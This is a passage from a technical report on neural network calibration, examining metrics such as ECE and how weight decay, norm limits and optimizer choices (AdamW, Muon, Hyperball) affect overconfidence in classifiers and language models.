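Language models before instruction tuning (the stage that teaches them to follow requests) mostly avoid the divergence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The paper attributes this to language model developers watching the held-out loss and stopping before it rises, whereas people training classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss starts to rise. If no small change to the weights can lower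 the held-out loss, rescaling the logits can't lower it either, so the best temperature is 1.

The lowest point on a loss curve is a weaker condition, however, because it is a minimum only along the path that training took. At that point, refinement error may still be falling as fast as calibration error is rising. This explains how Berta and colleagues could find calibration error at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. In single-pass training, this calibration error should be small, because each new batch is in effect held-out data and training itself corrects the logit scale.

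Instruction tuning can also improve accuracy while making a model's probabilities worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning improved accuracy by 3.7 percent on average but raised the ECE by 13.1 percent. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.74 percent to the ECE. Comparing finished models can't show whether larger weights caused the higher ECE, because tuning also changes the training data and often the objective.

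Training on repeated data produces a divergence similar to the one on CIFAR-100. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a conventional language model with 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs. Validation loss eventually rose, but scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving. On these benchmarks, the model's answer is the option with the lowest log loss. The loss rose on both correct and incorrect options, but it rose more on the incorrect ones, so the model ranked the options better. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model had become overconfident on some stretches of text. They did not measure calibration. Fitting a temperature at each checkpoint would test for overconfidence directly.

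Sometimes, though, task performance worsens along with the loss. When they trained conventional models on 1 billion tokens for 96 epochs, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters worsened both the validation loss and the benchmark scores. Anyone training on repeated data therefore needs to measure task accuracy as well as validation loss.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifier designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer design, had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8 percent and 0.038. Fitting a temperature reduced the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The models differ in architecture, pretraining and regularization, so the comparison does not identify the cause. But it shows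 the danger of monitoring the ECE without the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone who saw only 0.094 might restrain the weights further, which would lower the confidence of a network that was already underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues also found that a correction fitted on ordinary images can make calibration worse on degraded ones. Blur, noise and similar corruptions generally raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the underconfidence of the newer networks. At the highest level of corruption, the ECE of EVA, another of these designs, was 0.034 higher with the temperature fitted on clean images than with no correction. The held-out set should therefore resemble the data the network will be used on.

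### Why the weight norm is a poor gauge

A position paper by Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, proves that two training runs can compute the same function at every step while their weight norms move further and further apart. The proof covers networks that are scale-invariant in all their weights. One run uses gradient descent with momentum, a fixed learning rate η₀ and ordinary weight decay. The other raises the learning rate at step t to

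η_t = η₀ · α^(−2t−1)

with α slightly below 1, and adjusts the weight decay to match. Its weights at step t are then exactly α^(−t) times those of the ordinary run.

Making the weights of a scale-invariant network c times as large means the learning rate has to grow by a factor of c². The gradient becomes c times smaller, and each step must be c times longer to turn the larger weight vector by the same angle. With a momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem permits α = 0.9995. After 10,000 steps, the inflated run's weight norm is about 150 times as large as the ordinary run's, but both networks predict the same probabilities.

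In a real network, a single norm over all the weights combines this harmless growth with growth in the output layer, which does raise confidence. Logging each layer's norm separately distinguishes the two.

Weight growth also depends on the optimizer. Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. With Adam, the weight norm kept growing after training accuracy reached 100 percent, but with momentum gradient descent at the same learning rate it stayed nearly constant. Test error was similar, so the norm did not predict accuracy. The Adam network may still have become more overconfident, but only the logit gaps and the fitted temperature would show this, and Zhang and Louis did not report calibration.

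A nearly flat norm doesn't rule out overconfidence either, because a 7 percent rise can double the logits of a ten-layer network. The curvature of the loss is not a dependable substitute. Morosini and colleagues tracked it alongside test ECE in a small CIFAR-10 network and found a correlation of 0.97 under stochastic gradient descent, but only 0.15 under AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and a slightly negative correlation under Muon.

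### The limits of the ECE

The ECE is not on the list of things to log because its value depends on the binning and the sample size as well as on the network. Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.85 and are right 95 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 85 percent of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.10. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that when bins have equal width, most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top few bins, which then dominate the result. Bins that hold equal numbers of predictions avoid this.

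Chance differences between confidence and accuracy also raise the ECE, because the formula ignores their sign. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,500 predictions, all at a confidence near 0.9, and these are sorted into 15 equal groups, each group of 100 will miss its expected accuracy by about 0.024 on average. The ECE will therefore be about 0.024 instead of zero. With 15,000 predictions it would be about 0.008. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that this bias depends more strongly on sample size when the model is better calibrated. Improvements late in a calibration effort are thus the hardest to measure, and ECEs from held-out sets of different sizes are not comparable.

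*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that any estimator of the squared calibration error fails badly on some data distribution, however large the sample. The paper's own estimator, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, subtracts each confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and multiplies the differences of neighbouring predictions. The average of these products estimates the squared calibration error. Neighbours have almost the same confidence but independent outcomes, so random errors cancel in the average and a shared bias remains.

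In expectation, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls well below it only if accuracy varies erratically between predictions with similar confidence. Sampling error is a bigger concern for monitoring. With 10,000 predictions, the general guarantee is only that the estimate lies within about 0.03 of its expected value 95 percent of the time, and a network whose confidence is off by 0.05 everywhere has a squared calibration error of only 0.0025. The guarantee covers the worst case, so typical sampling errors should be smaller.

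Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use cross-validation instead. They fit a recalibration model on four fifths of the held-out data and apply it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every prediction has had its turn. For the average absolute gap, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i s_i · (a_i − c_i)

where c_i is the confidence, a_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s_i is +1 or −1 depending on whether the recalibration model places the true probability above or below c_i. Choosing the wrong sign can only lower the expected result, so the method gives a lower bound on average. Adding up the terms with s_i = −1 separately gives the amount of overconfidence, and the others give the underconfidence. Simple confidence minus accuracy can't do this, because opposite errors cancel in it.

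Berta, Braun and colleagues tested the method on data with a known calibration error. To create it, they took real classifiers' predictions on tabular data and drew new labels from probabilities that another model had learned from the real outcomes. For two-class problems, most estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for the cross-validated versions. In overall accuracy, though, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-count bins. It was clearly better with more than two classes, when the aim is to check the whole set of probabilities. Equal-count bins are good enough for a routine check of top-class confidence if the number of bins and examples stays fixed.

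Even a perfect estimate of calibration error is not enough on its own to evaluate a model, because the error can fall while the predictions get worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a recalibration method that replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Averaged over seven CIFAR-100 networks, the method reduced calibration error by more than 90 percent, but accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. The Brier score, which is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, more than doubled, showing that the predictions had become worse.

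The Brier score and the log loss are proper scores, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. A report on a trained classifier should include at least one of them alongside the ECE. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, which makes it more sensitive to growing logits. When the ten-layer network's weights grew by 10 percent, its log loss rose by 71 percent, but its Brier score would rise by only 12 percent, from 0.211 to 0.237. The Brier score is steadier, and Berta and colleagues suggest using it to choose a checkpoint when fitting a temperature at every epoch is too much trouble.

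## Choosing and applying a penalty or a norm limit

When confidence grows faster than accuracy in a training log, there are two ways to limit the weights in the next run. A penalty adds a term to the training loss that increases with the size of the weights, so they stop growing once further growth would raise the penalty more than it lowers the rest of the loss. A norm constraint sets a maximum size and has no effect on weights below it. The two can lead to the same network, but using a penalty means choosing its strength instead of a maximum size.

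### How a penalty creates a ceiling

The standard penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss. Its slope for each weight is λ times that weight, so a step of gradient descent becomes

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

where g is the gradient of the log loss and η is the learning rate. Each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ and then makes the usual update.

Take again the classifier with a single weight w and a single training example, with x = 1 and label +1. Without a penalty, w grows like log t forever. With one, the loss is log(1 + e^−w) + (λ/2)w², which is lowest where

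1 / (1 + e^w) = λw

The left side is the probability of the wrong class, which is also the strength of the upward push on w. As w grows, this push shrinks and the downward pull, given by the right side, increases, so the two are equal at exactly one value of w.

| λ | w at the optimum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 0.999 |

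Each tenfold cut in λ adds only about 2 to w. The equation doesn't include held-out accuracy, so a given λ produces the right confidence only by chance unless it is tuned on held-out data.

In a deep network, a small change in the norm goes with a large change in λ. For a network that follows the c^L rule, adding the penalty to Lyu and Li's formula for the growth of the norm shows that growth stops when

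L · average of q/(1 + e^q) = λ‖θ‖²

where q is the logit gap on a training example. In the ten-layer network, the 10 percent rise in the weights that took confidence from 0.881 to 0.994 corresponds to a tenfold cut in λ, if the direction of the weights stays the same. A search over λ can therefore move in factors of three or ten, but a search over limits on the total norm of such a network needs steps of a few percent.

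### When a constraint gives the same solution

Max-norm projection is the simplest constraint. After each optimizer step, it checks the norm of a weight matrix (or of the weights leading into one unit) against a limit c:

if ‖W‖ > c, then W ← c · W/‖W‖

Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023) explain how such a limit relates to a penalty in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*. At a minimum θ* of the penalized loss, the gradient of the log loss plus λθ* is zero. If we replace the penalty with a limit c equal to the norm of θ*, then θ* also meets the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for the constrained problem. These require that the gradient plus some non-negative multiple of θ be zero, and at θ* that multiple is λ. So for every λ there is a limit with the same candidate solution. In the one-weight example, a limit of 3.4 corresponds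 to λ = 0.01, and a limit of 5 to λ = 1/(5(1 + e^5)), or about 0.0013.

For a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, a penalty and its matching norm limit give the same solution. If the training data are separable, every finite limit has a matching positive penalty strength λ, because the log loss keeps falling as the weights grow. If the data are not separable, a limit larger than the norm of the optimal weights has no effect, whereas any positive penalty still shrinks the weights.

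In deep networks, a penalty and a norm limit correspond less closely. Many points can satisfy the first-order conditions, and two training runs may end at different ones. The training paths also differ, since a penalty pushes the weights toward zero from the first step and a limit acts only when the weights reach it. A single λ penalizes all layers with the same strength, while separate limits on each layer correspond to a different λ for each.

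The λ that matches a given norm limit also depends on the training data, so it can't be found without solving either the penalized or the constrained problem. If the next dataset has noisier labels, the same λ will produce a different norm, whereas a limit keeps the norm fixed and lets the matching λ change. A limit is therefore more direct when you already know roughly what logit scale the network should have.

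### Weight decay under Adam

Adding a penalty to the loss is the same as shrinking the weights separately under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, apart from small corrections. If the gradient includes the penalty, Adam divides the penalty's contribution by √v as well. A weight whose gradients are typically ten times as large as another's then shrinks at about a tenth of the rate.

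Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that no penalty strength makes Adam reproduce uniform shrinkage. They therefore take the shrinkage out of the gradient, which gives AdamW:

θ ← θ − η(u + λθ), with u = m/√v

On image classifiers, this change reduced test error by about 15 percent in relative terms. It also made the best λ much less dependent on the learning rate.

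Published values of λ can't always be compared directly, because the original formula does not multiply λ by the base learning rate, while later papers usually do, as does this report. At a learning rate of 0.001, a λ of 0.1 in the later convention equals 0.0001 in the original.

The same λ also sets a very different ceiling under AdamW than it does as a penalty in the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, start from updates of bounded size. If an update can lengthen the weights by at most η while decay removes the fraction ηλ, growth must stop when

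‖W‖(1 − ηλ) + η = ‖W‖

which gives ‖W‖ = 1/λ. The argument works for any norm that bounds the updates. For Adam, the relevant norm is roughly the largest change in any single weight. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges while using the whole training set at every step, it ends at a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the log loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. (The learning rate must not increase, its sum over all steps must be infinite, and m must not average over a longer period than v.) Decoupled decay then acts as a constraint and not as a price.

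In the one-weight example, a penalty in the loss with λ = 0.1 stops w at 1.6, with a confidence of 0.84. If AdamW converges with the same λ, w ends at 10, with a confidence of 0.99995, because Adam's division by √v keeps the upward steps near full size even when the gradient is tiny. To stop at 1.6, AdamW would need a λ of about 0.6.

### The 1/λ ceiling under Muon

Muon instead limits the spectral norm of each update. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and its spectral norm is the largest of them. Muon replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all 1, then multiplies that matrix by η, so every update has a spectral norm of η. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the balance w = w(1 − λη) + η then applies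 to the spectral norm and gives a ceiling of 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight matrix can settle at a spectral norm above 10.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that Muon with decoupled decay in effect minimizes the loss subject to this limit. If a matrix starts above the limit, each step multiplies the bound on the excess by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the bound halves about every 700 steps. Once the matrix is within the limit, it stays there.

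Capping each layer's spectral norm at 10 still limits confidence weakly, because a ten-layer ReLU network could then stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of 10^10.

### Where the norm usually settles

Weights reach 1/λ only if the updates keep pointing in the same direction. With small random batches, many updates partly cancel. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, calculates where the norm settles if updates eventually become independent of the weights. The average squared norm then follows

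‖θ_t‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖θ_{t−1}‖² + η²C

where C is the average squared length of u. Setting the two norms equal gives

‖θ‖² = ηC / (λ(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ηC / (2λ)

For AdamW without momentum, C is about 1 per weight. Momentum makes each update smaller but successive updates more alike, and the two effects roughly cancel. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight therefore has a size of about √0.005, or 0.07, far below the worst case of 10.

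Unlike the 1/λ ceiling, this equilibrium depends on the learning rate. In most training runs, the learning rate falls towards the end, which lowers the equilibrium norm and shrinks the weights. Chou's correction sets λ in proportion to the current learning rate, so that the fraction of the weights removed per step is proportional to η² and the equilibrium norm stays constant.

The independence assumption is doubtful for an output layer whose growth keeps lowering the loss, because successive updates then point partly in the same direction. The layer's norm should end up between the random-walk value and the ceiling, but its exact value has to be measured.

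### Limits that adapt during training

Constrained Parameter Regularization (CPR), the method of Franke and colleagues, gives each weight matrix its own upper bound κ and its own penalty strength m, which starts at zero. With R(W) = ½‖W‖², the method follows each ordinary optimizer update with two steps:

m ← max(0, m + μ(R(W) − κ))
W ← W − mW

The penalty strengthens while R is above κ and weakens while R is below it. Franke and colleagues fix μ at 1, so the penalty adjusts quickly. Starting from m = 0, if R exceeds a bound of 100 by 0.01, the matrix shrinks by 1 percent in a single step. R then falls to about 98, and m returns to zero. Because the penalty adjusts only after R passes the bound, the matrix can briefly exceed it, which projection would prevent.

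Franke and colleagues offer four ways to choose κ:

- the same value for every matrix
- a multiple of each matrix's initial R
- the value of R after a set number of steps
- the value of R at the first step where its growth begins to slow

The last option has no number to tune. With it, a small GPT-2 model matched AdamW's performance using two thirds of the training budget, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was more accurate than with AdamW. But confidence may not match accuracy at the point where weight growth slows, so anyone using this rule to prevent overconfidence still has to check the fitted temperature.

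Soft weight rescaling pulls each layer's norm back towards its initial value. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, developed it to help networks keep learning from new data. After each update, it multiplies layer l by

c_l = (s·‖W_l at initialization‖ + (1 − s)·‖W_l‖) / ‖W_l‖

with s between 0 and 1. This leaves the layer with a weighted average of its initial and current norms. If an update can lengthen the layer by at most δ, its norm can settle no higher than δ(1 − s)/s above the initial value. For s = 0.01, that is 99δ.

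The method also keeps the biases in proportion. It multiplies the biases of layer l by the product c_1·c_2·…·c_l, so the rescaling multiplies all logits by the same number and no prediction changes. In a three-layer ReLU network with a factor of 0.99 in each layer, the biases shrink by about 1, 2 and 3 percent from the first layer to the last, and the logits shrink by about 3 percent. Ordinary decay would shrink all the biases by the same fraction, which can change the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, Oh and colleagues found that proportional rescaling left test accuracy unchanged at every scale they tried, while non-proportional rescaling lowered it.

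### Limits on singular values

Matrices with the same weight norm can differ in how strongly they amplify their input. A 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has a norm of 10 and leaves the length of every vector unchanged. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero has the same norm but stretches one direction tenfold. Spectral methods limit the largest singular value directly.

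Newhouse and colleagues compare several such rules. The table shows how each one, along with ordinary decay, changes a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 1 when the limit is 2.

| Rule | What it changes | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, ηλ = 0.01 | shrinks everything by the same fraction | 3.96, 2.97, 0.99 |
| Spectral weight decay, strength 0.1 | shrinks only the largest value | 3.6, 3, 1 |
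| Spectral normalization | rescales the matrix so that the largest value meets the limit | 2, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | sets only the largest value to the limit | 2, 3, 1 |
| Spectral cap | lowers every value above the limit to it | 2, 2, 1 |

Spectral normalization enforces the limit but also shrinks directions that were already well within it. The spectral hammer corrects only the largest singular value at each step. If the second-largest is also above the limit, it stays there until the next step, so the hammer doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within the limit. Newhouse and colleagues consider the hammer better suited to Adam, whose updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions.

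Capping singular values exactly requires a full decomposition of the matrix, which is slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap. Their soft cap applies two polynomials in turn, x − αx³ and then x + αx³. With α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 by 2.7 percent and one of 0.1 by only 0.0003 percent. At each step, the method solves for the smallest α that cancels the largest growth a Muon update could cause. The guarantee holds for Muon but not for AdamW, because AdamW's updates have no fixed spectral norm. A hard cap uses a closer but fixed approximation, whose errors can build up as the learning rate approaches zero.

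On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues trained three-layer networks with Muon and each of seven restraints. Only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay. The others came within four points, and the hammer did not keep the weights within its limit.

### Decay on scale-invariant layers

None of these rules directly lowers confidence when it acts on a layer followed by normalization. Van Laarhoven showed that decay on such layers works through the effective learning rate, which is how far a step turns the weight vector. Li, Chen and Yang (2020), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay*, give a simple proof that the penalty leaves the goal of training unchanged. Write the weights as W = kA, where k is their length and A their direction. The penalized loss is then

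L(A) + (λ/2)k²

The first term depends only on the direction and the second only on the length, so the penalty does not favour any direction. The total also has no minimum, because reducing the length always lowers it and the length cannot be zero.

The length k does affect the steps. The theorem by Zhang and Louis implies that a step of plain gradient descent turns the weights by an angle proportional to η/k². Adam and Muon normalize their updates, so their angle is proportional to η/k. If nothing restrains k, it grows, the turns become tiny and learning slows down. When Li and colleagues removed decay from the normalized weights of a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the ImageNet training set dropped sharply. Removing decay therefore caused underfitting, even though decay is meant to prevent overfitting.

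Li and colleagues also prove that plain gradient descent without decay can follow the same path if the learning rate rises on a suitable schedule. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the learning rate would have to grow about 7.4-fold over 100,000 steps.

An experiment in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the norm itself matters in these layers. It compared two language models trained with AdamW with the same product ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. Their training losses were nearly identical, although two of the tracked attention matrices had norms about twice as large in the second model. The equilibrium formula predicts both results, because the norm is proportional to √(η/λ), which doubles, while the angle turned per step depends mainly on ηλ, which stays the same.

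The equilibrium also explains why the gradient norm rises late in long training runs. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) derives that the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in a normalized layer settles at √(2λ/η), so it rises as the learning rate η falls. Defazio's AdamC keeps the ratio constant by multiplying the weight decay λ by η_t/η_max, the current learning rate relative to its peak. In a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, this correction removed most of the rise in the gradient norm, stabilized the weight norm and lowered the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) also found AdamC slightly better than AdamW.

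Chou arrives at the same correction as Defazio but disputes the explanation, which relies on the gradient being perpendicular to the weights. Chou trained a vision transformer with a version of AdamW that removed the perpendicular part's contribution to the weight norm, and accuracy barely changed (77.15 percent, compared with 77.45 percent).

Defazio does not apply the correction to the output layer, an exception worth keeping if overconfidence is a concern. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, the correction also cuts λ to a tenth, which raises the 1/λ ceiling tenfold. This does not affect the logit scale in an inner layer, but in the output layer it would let the logits grow larger.

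### Training with a fixed norm

If decay on inner layers only controls how fast they turn, an optimizer can control that speed directly and keep the norm constant. Wen and colleagues do this with Hyperball, which wraps around Adam or Muon. With R for a matrix's initial norm and N(X) for X divided by its norm, the update is

W ← R · N( W − ηR · N(u) )

Hyperball gives every step length ηR, then rescales the weight matrix to norm R. The learning rate η therefore directly sets the relative size of the step, and the weight decay coefficient λ is no longer needed. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more tokens to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball, and about 10 percent more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. Across model widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 with weight decay.

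These gains come from optimization. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, prove that fixed-norm and ordinary training are equivalent on a scale-invariant network if their effective learning rates and momentum match. In tests on a modified GPT-2, converting the learning rates at each step made Muon with Hyperball reproduce ordinary Muon's loss curve, and vice versa. Comparing the two is complicated because the same schedule can change their effective rates by different amounts. Lowering the learning rate to 10 percent of its peak lowered the effective rate to 10 percent under Hyperball, but to an average of 4.7 percent under the ordinary optimizer.

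Fixing a matrix's norm does not necessarily fix the logit scale either. Wen and colleagues apply Hyperball only to the attention and feed-forward matrices, and leave the embeddings and normalization gains free. They note that multiplying a matrix by c and dividing the preceding gains by c leaves the network's function unchanged, so free gains can undo the limit. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fixes the norms of the weights but adds learnable magnitudes, which also allow the scale to change. The setup in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) comes closer to limiting confidence because it also fixes the norm of the output matrix. A variant of all these methods, the target norm schedule, changes the norm during training.

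### Which parameters to restrain for confidence

| Network | What sets the logit scale | What to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers without normalization | every layer | all layers, with biases in proportion |
| Normalization before a linear output layer | the last gains and shifts, and the output layer | both together |
| nGPT | a learned multiplier for each token | the multipliers |

In the case in the second row, restraining only the output matrix can fail completely. Suppose the weight in the one-weight example is a product, w = ab, where a is a gain and b an output weight. If the penalty covers only b, training can keep lowering the loss by making a larger and b smaller, and confidence has no ceiling. Many training recipes exempt gains from decay. If the penalty covers both factors, the optimum has a = b and a confidence of exactly 1 − λ. For λ = 0.1 this is 0.90, compared with 0.84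 for a single weight.

Decay on the inner layers mainly affects learning speed, so it should be set separately from the restraint on the output. Soft weight rescaling does this, using one coefficient for the classifier and another for the layers before it.

One can choose a first value for the limit using the temperature fitted after an earlier run. If the best temperature was 2, the logits were about twice as large as they should have been. In a network with a normalization layer just before the output layer, one could hold the normalization's gains and shifts fixed and limit the output layer's norm, including any biases, to half its value at the end of that run. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, the equivalent is to limit each layer's norm to its value at the end of that run divided by 2^(1/10), or about 1.07. This is only a starting point, because a limit during training also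 changes what the network learns. With smaller logits, correctly classified examples continue to produce sizeable gradients, so the weights may end up pointing in a different direction.

### The cost of tight limits

Newhouse and colleagues tested how far one can tighten spectral limits before performance suffers. They measured tightness by a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that two outputs never differ by more than K times the difference between their inputs. For a ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is such a bound, though Newhouse and colleagues rescale the norms to account for the width of each layer. A small K limits confidence because it limits how much the logits can change when the input changes.

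On a small task, the limits did little harm to performance. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though the baseline used a different optimizer and may have been poorly tuned. The limits made performance much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Restraint | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Token accuracy | Validation loss |
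|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 3.280 |

The last model needed four times as many training tokens as the baseline to match it. The models with weight limits had no layer normalization, and the same design diverged without the limits. The limits therefore replaced the usual means of keeping training stable.

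A bound of 10^264 is almost useless for predicting how the network behaves on real inputs. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound is so large because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, and real inputs do not trigger all of them at once.

The drop to 21.2 percent also does not show that low confidence must reduce accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues note that dividing a classifier's logits by K turns a bound of K into a bound of 1 without changing any predictions. They did not do this because they wanted a small bound at every layer. Limiting every matrix restricts which functions the network can compute, whereas limiting the output scale mainly restricts its confidence. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the limit for each matrix or the final logit scale, so they tried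 many values.

Newhouse and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 comes closest to isolating the effect on confidence. They compared two small networks with the same accuracy of about 45 percent. One, trained with Muon and a soft cap, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the tighter bound gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered test images. When the researchers altered the images to mislead the networks, that probability fell slowly, while the other network's fell sharply. The lower probability at equal accuracy is consistent with the soft cap reducing confidence, but the networks also used different optimizers. The comparison doesn't show better calibration either, because that would require comparing each network's average confidence with its accuracy.

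## Does restraining the weights restrain confidence?

In most published experiments, restraining the weights also restrains confidence. A network trained with more weight decay usually has a lower ECE, and the ECE often keeps falling even when the decay is strong enough to reduce accuracy. The size of the effect varies greatly between tasks, and too much decay makes a network underconfident or stops it from learning at all. Some researchers also argue that restrained networks produce worse probabilities than unrestrained ones when both have their logits rescaled after training.

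### Decay sweeps on image classifiers

In the best-known experiment, published in 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet at a range of weight decay strengths, with data augmentation and batch normalization as the only other regularization. The error rate was lowest in the middle of the range. The expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling as decay increased well past that point, and rose slightly only at the very end of the range. Guo and colleagues suspect that decay was by then strong enough to interfere with training.

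Practitioners, however, had been using less weight decay. Batch normalization seemed to make it less necessary for accuracy, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as models from earlier years. Tuning decay for accuracy alone would have left calibration well short of its best.

The sweep doesn't show how decay lowered the ECE, because a single decay setting for the whole network changes both the logit scale and how fast the inner weights change direction. The result is also old, and according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the models that prompted this research. Hekler and colleagues found that some are even underconfident.

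Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, suspected that the usual weight decay strength for a ResNet, 0.0001, was too weak to have much effect. They trained a ResNet at higher strengths. Up to 0.001, more decay improved both the held-out log loss and the ECE. At 0.003 and above, all the weights shrank to zero (around epoch 50 at 0.003), leaving a network that gives every input the same answer.

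They also worked out how large the logits should have been. They took the network trained at strength 0.0001, found the temperature that gave the best log loss on test images, and divided the typical length of its logit vector by that temperature. None of the strengths they tried came close to this target. Strengths up to 0.001 left the logits far above it, and strengths of 0.003 or more reduced them to zero.

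A toy network shows how decay can jump over the right logit scale. Suppose each of ten layers has a single weight a, so that the logit gap on the one training example is q = a^10. The gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other nine weights, so it fades when they are small. Growth and decay balance where

q^0.8 / (1 + e^q) = λ

The left side peaks at about 0.27, where q = 1.07 and the confidence is 0.745. If λ is just below this peak, the confidence can settle near 0.75. If λ is above it, decay outweighs growth at every size, so the weights shrink to zero and the confidence falls to 0.5. No value of λ makes the confidence settle at 0.6, though a norm limit could.

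Real ResNets are much more complicated than this chain, but Joo and Chung describe a similar problem, in which decay overwhelmed the gradient. They suggested adapting each parameter's decay rate to the size of its gradients, but noted that this would require a rule for updating the rates. Constrained Parameter Regularization has a rule of this kind, which adjusts a separate penalty for each weight matrix.

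The thresholds of 0.001 and 0.003 don't carry over to other training recipes. Joo and Chung used decoupled decay, which they describe as shrinking the weights by a fixed rate at each step. If λ = 0.003 is the fraction removed per step, decay alone would halve the weights in about 230 steps. In a recipe that multiplies λ by a learning rate of 0.1, halving them would take ten times as long.

### Tuned decay compared with none

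Fredsgaard and Schmidt made a more recent comparison on four kinds of data in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They mainly study ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, but also report results for single networks. They trained each network with momentum gradient descent at many decay strengths, including zero, and chose the strength with the lowest validation log loss. The table gives average test results without decay and with the chosen strength.

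| Data and network | Chosen λ | Error rate | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.00075 | 8.08% → 4.91% | 0.447 → 0.160 | 0.058 → 0.012 |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds), graph network | 0.00316 | 19.02% → 20.10% | 1.072 → 0.480 | 0.143 → 0.042 |
| Covertype (forest types), fully connected network | 0.000056 | 3.25% → 3.39% | 0.092 → 0.088 | 0.007 → 0.003 |
| AG News (news topics), LSTM | 0.000056 | 12.09% → 9.96% | 1.085 → 0.341 | 0.103 → 0.045 |

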